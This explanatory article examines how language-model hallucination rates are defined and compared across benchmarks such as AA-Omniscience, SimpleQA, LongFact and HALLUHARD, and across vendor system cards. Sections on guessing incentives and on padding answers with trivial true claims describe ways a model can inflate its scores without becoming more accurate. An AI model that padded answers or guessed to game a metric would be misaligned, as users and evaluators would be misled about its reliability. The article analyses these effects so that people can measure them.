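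Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning that 4% of its non-correct responses are errors. Its errors therefore can't exceed about 4% of all questions, so it also makes fewer errors than Fable 5.2 as a share of all questions. But Carbon gives fewer right answers too. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score can't be higher than 64, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 would therefore give at least a dozen more right answers than Carbon and about 8 to 12 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

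LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. With 1.7 billion parameters, it is tiny by current standards. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models generally answer more questions correctly, so a model this small probably reaches 8% by declining most of the test. If it answered 4 of 100 questions correctly, answered 8 incorrectly and declined 88, its benchmark rate would be 8%, but two-thirds of its answers would be wrong. On an earlier leaderboard for the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

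These rates also affect Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. A model that declined every question would get full marks for non-hallucination and zero for accuracy.

### What the benchmark's rate measures

The third rate is most useful for comparing models with the same accuracy, because it is then calculated over the same number of questions for each. When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. When GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it was more likely than Grok 4 to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

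A developer might want a model with low accuracy if it rarely hallucinates. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit systems with search tools, since it can look up an answer when it detects that it lacks one.

Comparisons between models with different accuracy are harder to interpret. The table gives all three rates for five models on the first version of the benchmark, calculated from their published accuracy and hallucination rates. The rate over attempted questions leaves out partially correct answers.

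| Model | Accuracy | Wrong over all questions | Wrong over attempted questions | Benchmark's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 43% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |

In its launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis highlighted Claude 4.5 Haiku as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, less than a third of GPT-5's. But the answers Haiku gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. The benchmark's rate is therefore little help to someone deciding whether to trust an answer one of these models has given.

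Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of questions correctly, and its 88% hallucination rate applies only to the other 46%, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports both figures but describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That can't be right, because the two percentages add up to 142% and no answer is both correct and incorrect. Subtracting the percentage of all questions it got wrong from its accuracy gives a net score between 13 and 14, in line with the 13 that the article reports.

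The benchmark's rate can also make a small change look large. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, less than two percentage points. The net score stayed level because the shares of right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount.

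The announcement also reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions, which makes it possible to calculate how much the partially correct answers affect its hallucination rate. They made up about 2.4% of its responses. Counting them as attempts lowers its hallucination rate over attempted questions from 26.2% to 25.5%.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model's two scores are the percentages of all questions and of attempted questions that it answers correctly. Subtracting the second score from 100% gives the percentage of attempted questions it answers incorrectly.

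SimpleQA also combines the two figures into an F-score, their harmonic mean, which works out as

F = 2*c* / (*n* + *m*),

where *n* is the number of questions and *m* the number attempted. Model C would get 0.91 and model D 0.52. The F-score discourages guessing less than it may seem to. One more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F-score. D would therefore gain by answering any question on which it had more than a 26% chance, even though most such guesses could be wrong.

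Wei and colleagues also suggested an alternative that gives one point for a right answer, none for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues used this for their net score, with a penalty of one point.

In 2025, researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question successor to SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected reference answers that were wrong or that other sources contradicted. They also revised the grading instructions but kept the F-score as the main measure. Because some reference answers changed, the same answer can count as a hallucination on SimpleQA and as correct on SimpleQA Verified.

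PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test of factual questions about people. OpenAI's 2025 system card (a document describing safety tests) for the models o3 and o4-mini gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. The two rates add up to less than 100%, which is consistent with both being shares of all questions, with refusals making up the rest. On that assumption, the other two rates would be as follows.

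| Model | Accuracy | Published hallucination rate | Wrong over attempted questions | Wrong over non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 57% | 75% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall than o1, and therefore more right and more wrong ones. o3's published hallucination rate is about double o1's, but its rate over attempted questions is less than 1.5 times as high. With the denominator that Artificial Analysis uses, o3 would look worse than o4-mini, even though o4-mini gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones.

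### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report only accuracy, which gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages models to guess. If a model guesses that the Orrin Street Bridge opened in 1931 and has a 20% chance of being right, it scores 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. Developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, so they have a reason to train models that always answer.

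OpenAI illustrated the problem with SimpleQA results for two of its models. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but all three of its hallucination rates are much higher: 75% against 26% of all questions, 76% against 54% of attempted questions, and 99% against 33% of questions not answered correctly.

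Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering is worth

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine it is 90%.

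No single penalty suits every use. Like FActScore, AA-Omniscience gives every error the same weight, although a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than most other errors. Artificial Analysis limits its argument to factual questions because an attempt that may fail can still be useful in other work, such as writing new software.

Jackson and colleagues have considered a smaller penalty for wrong answers. With the current one, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested, though all of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions. If a wrong answer lost half a point, a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of zero, well ahead of one that always declined. But answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one-third, so the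 benchmark would reward more guesses that are probably wrong.

The arithmetic shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from this incentive. Developers also train models on human preferences and on in-house tasks, which may reward or punish guessing differently.

### Questions with no right answer

If a question is about something that doesn't exist, the model should decline to answer or point out that the thing is invented. Every attempt to answer is wrong, so the hallucination rate over attempted questions would be 100% for any model that answered at least once. Evaluators therefore divide by all the questions, as Bang and colleagues did in their test with invented animals and medicines. They still have to decide how much a model must claim to know before its response counts as a hallucination.

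The choice of which responses to count as hallucinations made a large difference in a test of 57 models described in the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Score Calculation*. The researchers made up 200 two-part scientific names, in the style of *Homo sapiens*, and sorted the responses by how much the model claimed to know about each species. When they counted only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge, the rates were 0% to 0.5% for the leading models and about 65% for the weakest. When they also counted responses in which the model described its knowledge as limited, the rates ranged from roughly 0.5% to 92%.

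The choice resembles the dispute over hedged errors. A claim of limited knowledge warns the reader, but the response still treats an invented species as real.

The researchers avoided a single cutoff by using a score that gives partial credit. A refusal earns three points, a limited answer two, an intermediate answer one and a claim of extensive knowledge none, and the final score is the average over all the names. However, models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that claimed limited knowledge of all 200 species would average 2 points, as would a model that refused two-thirds of the time and claimed extensive knowledge the rest of the time. The first model's hallucination rate would be 100% if limited answers count as hallucinations and 0% if they don't, while the second's would be 33% either way.

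## Hallucination rates over claims and whole responses

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and evaluators measure hallucination in two ways. The claim rate is the share of all claims that are false. The response rate is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. The claim rate matters more to a reader who needs one detail from an answer, while the response rate matters more to someone who plans to use the whole answer.

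### From one rate to the other

Suppose every response contains *n* claims, and each claim is false with probability *q*, independently of the others. A claim is then true with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* claims are true with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The share of responses with at least one false claim is therefore

*R* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 2% of claims are false, errors are independent, and each response has 30 claims, about 45% of responses contain at least one error (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). The share is about 10% with 5 claims per response and 87% with 100.

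Longer responses can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If responses have 30 claims, cutting the share of hallucinated claims from 2% to 1% lowers the share of responses with at least one hallucination from 45% to 26%. If responses also grow to 60 claims, the share with at least one hallucination stays at 45%.

Errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of responses that contain one. A model that names the wrong designer for the Orrin Street Bridge may go on to describe that person's training and other bridges, and all of those claims will be false too. Suppose 100 responses contain 30 claims each, and 60 of the 3,000 claims are false, a claim rate of 2%. The response rate is 60% if each false claim is in a different response, but only 2% if the false claims completely fill two responses.

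Errors also cluster because some questions are harder than others. If the answers to half the questions contain no false claims and 4% of the claims in the other answers are false, the overall claim rate is still 2%, but the formula gives a response rate of 35% instead of 45%.

### Both rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates for both claims and whole responses, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A language model with web access extracted the claims and looked for errors. The claim rate is the share of claims with a minor or major error, but the response rate is the share of responses with at least one major error.

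The first three columns of numbers in the table come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the card. The last column estimates how many responses would contain an error of any size, using the formula above with the claim rate and the number of claims. This estimate assumes that errors are independent and all responses are equally long.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent |
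|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The published response rates are far below the estimates. Some of the gap must come from responses whose only errors are minor, and some probably comes from clustering, but the published figures don't separate the two. The choice of rate also changes how large the improvement looks, since gpt-5-thinking's claim rate is 65% lower than o3's and its response rate is 78% lower.

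OpenAI had people judge the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on 25% of the claims is high for a test that reports a 4.5% error rate.

According to Aigazine, the later system card for GPT-5.2 puts GPT-5 Thinking's hallucination rates at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, compared with 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's claim rate is about a quarter of the one in its own card, while its response rate is about 50% higher. Differences in the prompts, the grader or the method of extracting claims could each have contributed, so comparisons within one card are much safer than comparisons between cards.

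OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example of longer responses offsetting more accurate claims. In conversations where users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If the first figure means 23% fewer false claims, the number of claims needn't have risen much to explain the gap. For example, if GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response, 10% of them were false, and errors were independent, 65% of its responses would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 made 12.5 claims per response and 7.7% were false, the figure would be 63%, about 3% lower.

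OpenAI has since changed which rates it publishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the share of responses with any error and the share that repeated the error a user had flagged, but no claim rate. An August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reported both the claim rate and the response rate on three sets of prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts
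- conversations in which users had flagged an error
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts

The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts and by roughly 30% on the others. OpenAI counted responses with any factual error in this update, but only those with a major error in the GPT-5 card, so the response rates in the two are not comparable. OpenAI warns that the prompts are deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary use.

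OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) returns to the two measures from July and again omits the claim rate. The launch announcement for Astra gave a single hallucination rate, which changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that it was 4.2% in the first archived versions of the announcement, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said the changes were fixes meant to give the best estimate of the available models' performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the internal hallucination test and omits the number of test items.

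*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports a 16.7% "factual error rate" at low reasoning effort for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October, and interprets it as a share of responses. A reader can't compare this with Astra's 4.2% without knowing what was counted. If Blake's interpretation is right and Astra's figure is a share of claims, a larger share of Astra's responses could contain errors. If errors are independent, a 4.2% error rate per claim means that more than 16.7% of responses contain at least one error once each response has five claims.

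### How padding raises precision

A model can lower its claim-level hallucination rate without removing any errors. Suppose an answer about the Orrin Street Bridge contains ten claims, seven of them supported, for a factual precision of 70%. If the model adds ten supported claims that are trivial or repetitive, such as "The Orrin Street Bridge is a bridge", precision rises to 85% (17 of 20) even though the three errors remain.

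Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that trivial and repeated claims can inflate scores such as FActScore in this way. Their filter estimates how informative each claim is, then selects the most informative set in which no claim repeats another, and only that set is scored. In the bridge example, a perfect filter would remove the ten added claims and return the score to 70%. The filter uses language models to judge which claims are informative and which are repeated, so it can introduce errors of its own.

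This kind of padding does not change the response rate, because the answer contains an error with or without it. But the response rate discourages useful detail. A model that adds ten informative claims, each 98% likely to be true, has an 18% chance of introducing an error into an otherwise correct answer.

### SAFE and F1@K

Precision also ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model could score 100% by writing one safe sentence. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a score that rewards the number of supported facts as well as their share. The paper also introduced SAFE, the search-based checker, and LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long answers on 38 topics. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, half of them about concepts and half about specific objects such as people and places.

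SAFE checks a response in four steps:

1. A language model splits the response into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that a checker can understand it alone.
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. It searches Google for evidence on each remaining fact and labels the fact as supported or not supported.

SAFE agreed with the human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts from the original FActScore study. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76. This suggests that the human labels were a weak standard, though the annotators had checked facts only against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web.

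The score that combines precision with quantity is called F1@K. Let *S* be the number of supported facts in a response, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of supported facts a user is assumed to want. Then

precision *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*),

recall *R*<sub>K</sub> = min(*S* / *K*, 1),

F1@K = 2*P* *R*<sub>K</sub> / (*P* + *R*<sub>K</sub>),

and F1@K is zero if no fact is supported. "Recall" here doesn't measure whether the response includes the right facts, only whether it includes enough of them. The table gives the scores for four answers when *K* is 40.

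| Supported facts | Precision | Recall | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 17.5% | 0.28 |
| 17 of 20 (the same answer, padded) | 85% | 42.5% | 0.57 |

The answer with five correct facts has the best precision and the lowest F1@40. Whether that is fair depends on how many facts the user wanted. If five were enough, *K* should be 5, and the short answer would score 1.00 against 0.95 for the long one. At any larger whole-number *K*, the long answer scores higher. The paper uses *K* = 64 and *K* = 178, the median and maximum number of facts in the responses it collected, so its scores favor long answers.

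Padding increases F1@K more than it increases precision. The ten empty claims raise precision by 15 percentage points but double the F1@40 score, because they also increase recall. SAFE's relevance step might not catch them, since trivial claims about the bridge can still count as relevant.

Another approach is to report several scores for each model, as Ravichander and colleagues do in *HALoGEN*: a hallucination score, a response ratio (how often the model answers instead of declining) and a utility score. The response ratio shows whether a model with a low hallucination score answered most prompts or declined many. The scores can rank models differently, so someone choosing a model has to decide how much each score matters.

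### *HALLUHARD*

The rates in *HALLUHARD* are among the highest reported for recent models, and its design accounts for much of that. Each conversation in the benchmark opens with one of 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. Half of the research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half papers with more than 1,000. Fan and colleagues limited the papers and guidelines to those published early enough for the models to have seen them in training.

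Each conversation has three turns, and the model must cite sources in every one. For the legal, research and medical questions, the judge checks each claim's reference (whether the cited work exists and matches its citation) and its content (whether the work supports the claim), and a claim that fails either check is a hallucination. For example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described the benchmark as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. The reference is right but the content is wrong. The hallucination rate is

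*H* = hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions in each of these three domains. With three turns and up to five sampled claims per response, that gives at most 1,500 claims per domain for each model. They argue that sampling a fixed number of claims keeps short and long answers comparable. This stops long answers from dominating the total, but padding an answer with trivial claims can still improve its score, because a random sample from an answer with 17 of 20 claims supported will on average be 85% supported. Extracting only claims that have citations probably does more to exclude trivial claims, but it also leaves statements without citations unchecked.

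Programming needs a different method because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the response. The judge therefore reads the whole response, looking for commands that install nonexistent packages, imports of things that don't exist, and calls that use nonexistent functions or invented arguments. The hallucination rate is the share of the 600 responses that contain at least one such error.

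Fan and colleagues also tried an OpenAI model with built-in web search as the judge. It cost about three times as much as their own judge. It agreed with people slightly less often on content (84.9% of claims, against 87.9%) and slightly more often on references (98.0%, against 97.0%). The test was small, so these differences amount to a handful of claims.

The table shows results for some of the models, in percent. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages only the three domains that use claims.

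| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding (by response) | Published average | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 | 71.5 |
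| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 | 64.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 77.5 |

The published average combines three claim rates with one response rate, for coding. GPT-5 is five percentage points better than DeepSeek-Reasoner on this average, but slightly worse when coding is left out. If a typical coding response contained 20 installs, imports and function calls in total, and each were wrong independently, GPT-5.2-thinking's 32.2% response rate would correspond to an error rate of about 2% per item.

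Web search helped most with research and medical questions, but it slightly raised the hallucination rate for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding. On research questions, search reduced reference failures, which are citations to works that don't exist or have the wrong details, from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Content failures fell by a smaller proportion, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They think the two models differed because Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT cited more research papers.

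Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn, depending on the model, also reappeared in later turns, and hallucination rates rose over the conversation in the domains that require citations. This is direct evidence against treating errors as independent. In coding, the rate fell. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions becoming narrower, as when a user moves from building a program to fixing one function.

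More reasoning made answers longer but not always more accurate. On legal questions, 46.2% of Opus 4.5's claims were hallucinated at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort, while the number of claims in the sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Although the rate fell slightly, the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 550 to about 650 across the same number of responses, so readers would have encountered more errors.

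Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions to find out whether models were inventing things or struggling with obscure ones. Some questions asked about invented artworks and papers, and others about real but little-known ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. Obscure works may appear in the training data just enough for a model to guess rather than decline.

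### Why the same model scores 1% and 65%

OpenAI also tested its GPT-5 models on LongFact. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims about concepts and 1.4% of claims about objects, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, the rates were 0.7% and 0.8% (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). On *HALLUHARD*, which differs from OpenAI's LongFact test in nearly every evaluation choice, the same model's rate without search is 64.8%.

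| Choice | OpenAI's LongFact test | *HALLUHARD* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Concepts and objects, mostly well documented online | Law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, some of it obscure |
| Conversation | One question | Three turns |
| Citations | Not required | Required for factual claims |
| Reference | Whatever the grader finds on the web | The cited source, or for code, whether the package or function exists |
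| What counts as an error | A false claim | A citation that is wrong or doesn't support the claim, or an invented package, function or argument |
| Claims checked | All those relevant to the prompt | Up to five per response, each with a citation |
| Unit | Claim | Claim, or whole response for coding |
| Checker | o3 with browsing, ten claims at a time | GPT-5-mini, with the full text of sources for cited claims |
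| Averaging | Concepts and objects reported separately | Mean of four domains |

The citation rule is probably one of the most important differences. If gpt-5-thinking makes a true statement about a medical guideline but attributes it to the wrong document, LongFact counts the claim as correct and *HALLUHARD* counts it as a hallucination. The 64.8% therefore doesn't measure the share of the model's statements that are false.

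The choice of subject also affects the rate. OpenAI used the same grader and claim rate for FActScore's biography prompts as for LongFact. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking's rate was 3.7% on the biographies, about three times its rate on LongFact. For o3 it was 24.2%, compared with 5.9% on LongFact's concepts and 7.9% on its objects. Browsing removed most of this difference, lowering the biography rates to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3.

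## How far results from different studies can be compared

gpt-5-thinking scores about 1% on one test and 65% on another, and readers can work out why because both teams described their methods in detail. Many papers on hallucination leave out some of these details, which makes it hard to tell whether two rates differ because of the models or the evaluations.

### What papers report

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examines how well papers document human evaluations of hallucination. It covers 64 such evaluations in 61 papers from 2019 to 2024 and checks each for ten details, such as the definition, the instructions to annotators and the agreement between annotators. Only 8 evaluations came with all ten, and 14 came with fewer than half.

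Nearly all the evaluations defined hallucination, but a definition doesn't always specify what outputs should be checked against. For 11 papers, Schmidtová and colleagues could not tell what the annotators had used. A supplied source was by far the most common choice, while seven papers used external knowledge. Some definitions were also too vague to apply consistently. Under one definition, an output scored 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct", and gibberish received the same score.

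Researchers published no figure for agreement between annotators in 27 of the evaluations. Of the other 37, Schmidtová and colleagues class 20 as having high agreement, 15 medium and only 2 low. They suspect that researchers who found low agreement often did not report it. This seems likely, since even the specialists who labeled FaithBench had trouble agreeing on the disputed cases. Schmidtová and colleagues did not measure their own agreement either. One person read each paper, although two members of the team rechecked all the entries.

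Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the definitions into four groups:

- any factual error, however confidently the model states it (40%)
- a confident or plausible error (35%)
- output that is unfaithful to a supplied source (21%)
- output that contradicts itself (4%)

Definitions of hallucination probably vary more than the audit shows. For example, the audit puts *HalluLens* in the first group, although *HalluLens* does not count a false answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data.

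Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 (95.8%) said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 (16.7%) said their own work did so. That agreement gives limited support for defining hallucination as confident error, because the question covered both doubt that a model expresses and uncertainty that researchers estimate. A researcher can also consider uncertainty and hallucination different while using one to detect the other.

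An earlier audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024), which Kim and colleagues cite, found that the share of papers defining "hallucination" had fallen steadily since 2021. In the survey of human evaluations, only five of the 64 papers lacked a definition. The two results are compatible because that survey favored papers that used the word often, and papers that mention it only in passing are probably less likely to define it.

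Automatic evaluation is just as varied. Of the 105 methods that Qi and colleagues surveyed, 46.7% came with their own dataset or benchmark. These datasets often use labels that don't share a common scale. HaluEval, a large set of correct and hallucinated answers, uses only "yes" and "no". ANAH, a dataset in Chinese and English, separates contradictory statements from unverifiable ones, and a dataset about traffic incidents uses "no", "mild" and "severe". A mild hallucination about traffic could be contradictory or unverifiable, so converting labels from one dataset to another requires rereading the texts.

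### One prediction under several scoring rules

Some detectors mark the words they classify as hallucinated, and evaluators compare these marks with human annotations. Researchers call the result a "span-level" score, but the term covers several different measurements. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, illustrate this with a single prediction that scores from 0.27 to 1.00. The score depends on whether the annotators marked characters, words, entities (such as names and dates) or sentences, and on the metric used with each.

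For example, suppose a model writes, "The Orrin Street Bridge opened on 4 May 1931." The archive gives the date as 4 May 1932, and a detector marks "4 May 1931". In the table, precision is the share of the detector's marks that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' marks that the detector found. F1 combines the two.

| Unit | What the annotators mark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
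|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | The final "1" | 1 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 0.18 |
| Word | "1931" | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| Entity | "4 May 1931" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Sentence | The whole sentence | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |

A researcher could call any of these a span-level F1 score. The detector found the error every time, but it scores lower under the first two rules because it also marked correct text around the wrong digit.

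The range from 0.27 to 1.00 also comes from one illustration, so it doesn't show how much scores usually vary. To examine this, Belikova and Rykov used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's marks separate. They compared 6,280 pairs of annotations that marked different text in the same output. In 22.3% of the pairs, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's, which suggests they found the same error but disagreed about where it began or ended.

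In one test, one annotator served as the detector, and everything the other annotators had marked served as the reference. In 376 cases, the first annotator's marks lay entirely inside the reference. The average score for these cases was 0.03 when the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.61 for character-level F1, and 1.00 for Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov designed to give full credit to any mark contained in the reference.

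The new metric has an obvious weakness, which the paper tested. A detector that marked a single character inside each error would also score 1.00, although it would cover only 3.1% of the annotated text on average. The paper therefore recommends reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a metric that measures how much text overlaps.

*Mycelium* also includes a general formula for the score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B*:

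S(*d*; *B*) = E[μ(Π(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*)), ℓ)].

Here *x* is the input to the language model, *y* is its output and *E* is the evidence. Π converts the detector's result into the benchmark's format, for instance by turning marked words into one verdict on the whole response. The metric μ compares the converted result with the benchmark's label ℓ, and E[...] is the average over the benchmark's examples. Changing any of these can change the score even if the detector stays the same.

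Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only when all these parts are "sufficiently compatible". They don't say how similar the parts must be, so the formula is more useful for finding differences between two studies than for deciding whether those differences matter.

### Metrics that disagree about the same models

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six sets of metrics on four datasets, using responses from 37 language models for two of the datasets. The simplest metrics measure how closely a response matches the wording or meaning of the source or a correct answer. Another metric turns the response into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The study also included GPT-4 as a judge and Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue.

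Most of the metrics correlated weakly with one another. They led to opposite conclusions about some of Google's Gemma models, which often declined to answer. A refusal has little in common with the source, so a metric based on similarity to the source gave these models low scores. Critic and GPT-4 gave the models higher scores because a refusal contains no unsupported claim.

A metric's accuracy also varied by dataset. On three sets of dialogue responses from the BEGIN benchmark, Critic's agreement with human labels was between 0.74 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect. On two parts of HaluEval it was 0.49 and 0.53, about what guessing would give. One of those parts is also dialogue, so the change of task can't fully explain the drop. GPT-4's agreement varied less, from 0.66 to 0.84.

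Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. Two of the metrics labeled every response in two of the BEGIN sets as hallucinated. Most of those responses really were hallucinated, so the two metrics often agreed with each other and with the more accurate ones, even though they didn't distinguish hallucinated responses from the rest.

Qi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a model's apparent performance can depend more on the metric than on the model. That conclusion is fair for the metrics tested, but several are now old and simple. The study used only one general-purpose language model as a judge, so it doesn't establish how much current judges would disagree.

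### Requirements for detector benchmarks

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, list seven properties that a benchmark for detectors should have:

- hallucinations that models produced naturally, not on request
- test labels that people have verified
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes, to test how detectors cope with them
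- both contradictions and unsupported statements
- outputs from several language models
- several subject areas

The TRIVIA+ paper lists seven properties of benchmarks and reports that none of the 23 existing benchmarks it reviews has all of them. TRIVIA+ does, but this is not strong evidence of its quality because the same researchers wrote the list and built the benchmark to satisfy it. The list also leaves out some of the choices that make results hard to compare. For example, a benchmark could have all seven properties without documenting how annotators treated true statements that were not in the source.

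To make HaluEval, researchers had a model write wrong answers deliberately. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained on these examples reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval's test questions. When they trained the same type of detector on natural hallucinations from RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, it scored only 0.671 and 0.663. Deliberate errors seem to have recognizable features that natural ones lack, so a high score on HaluEval may be a poor guide to how well a detector works in ordinary use.

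Part of the gap comes from the F1 score itself, which depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that flagged every answer would score 0.67 on HaluEval, where half the answers are hallucinated, and 0.52 on TRIVIA+, where 35% are.

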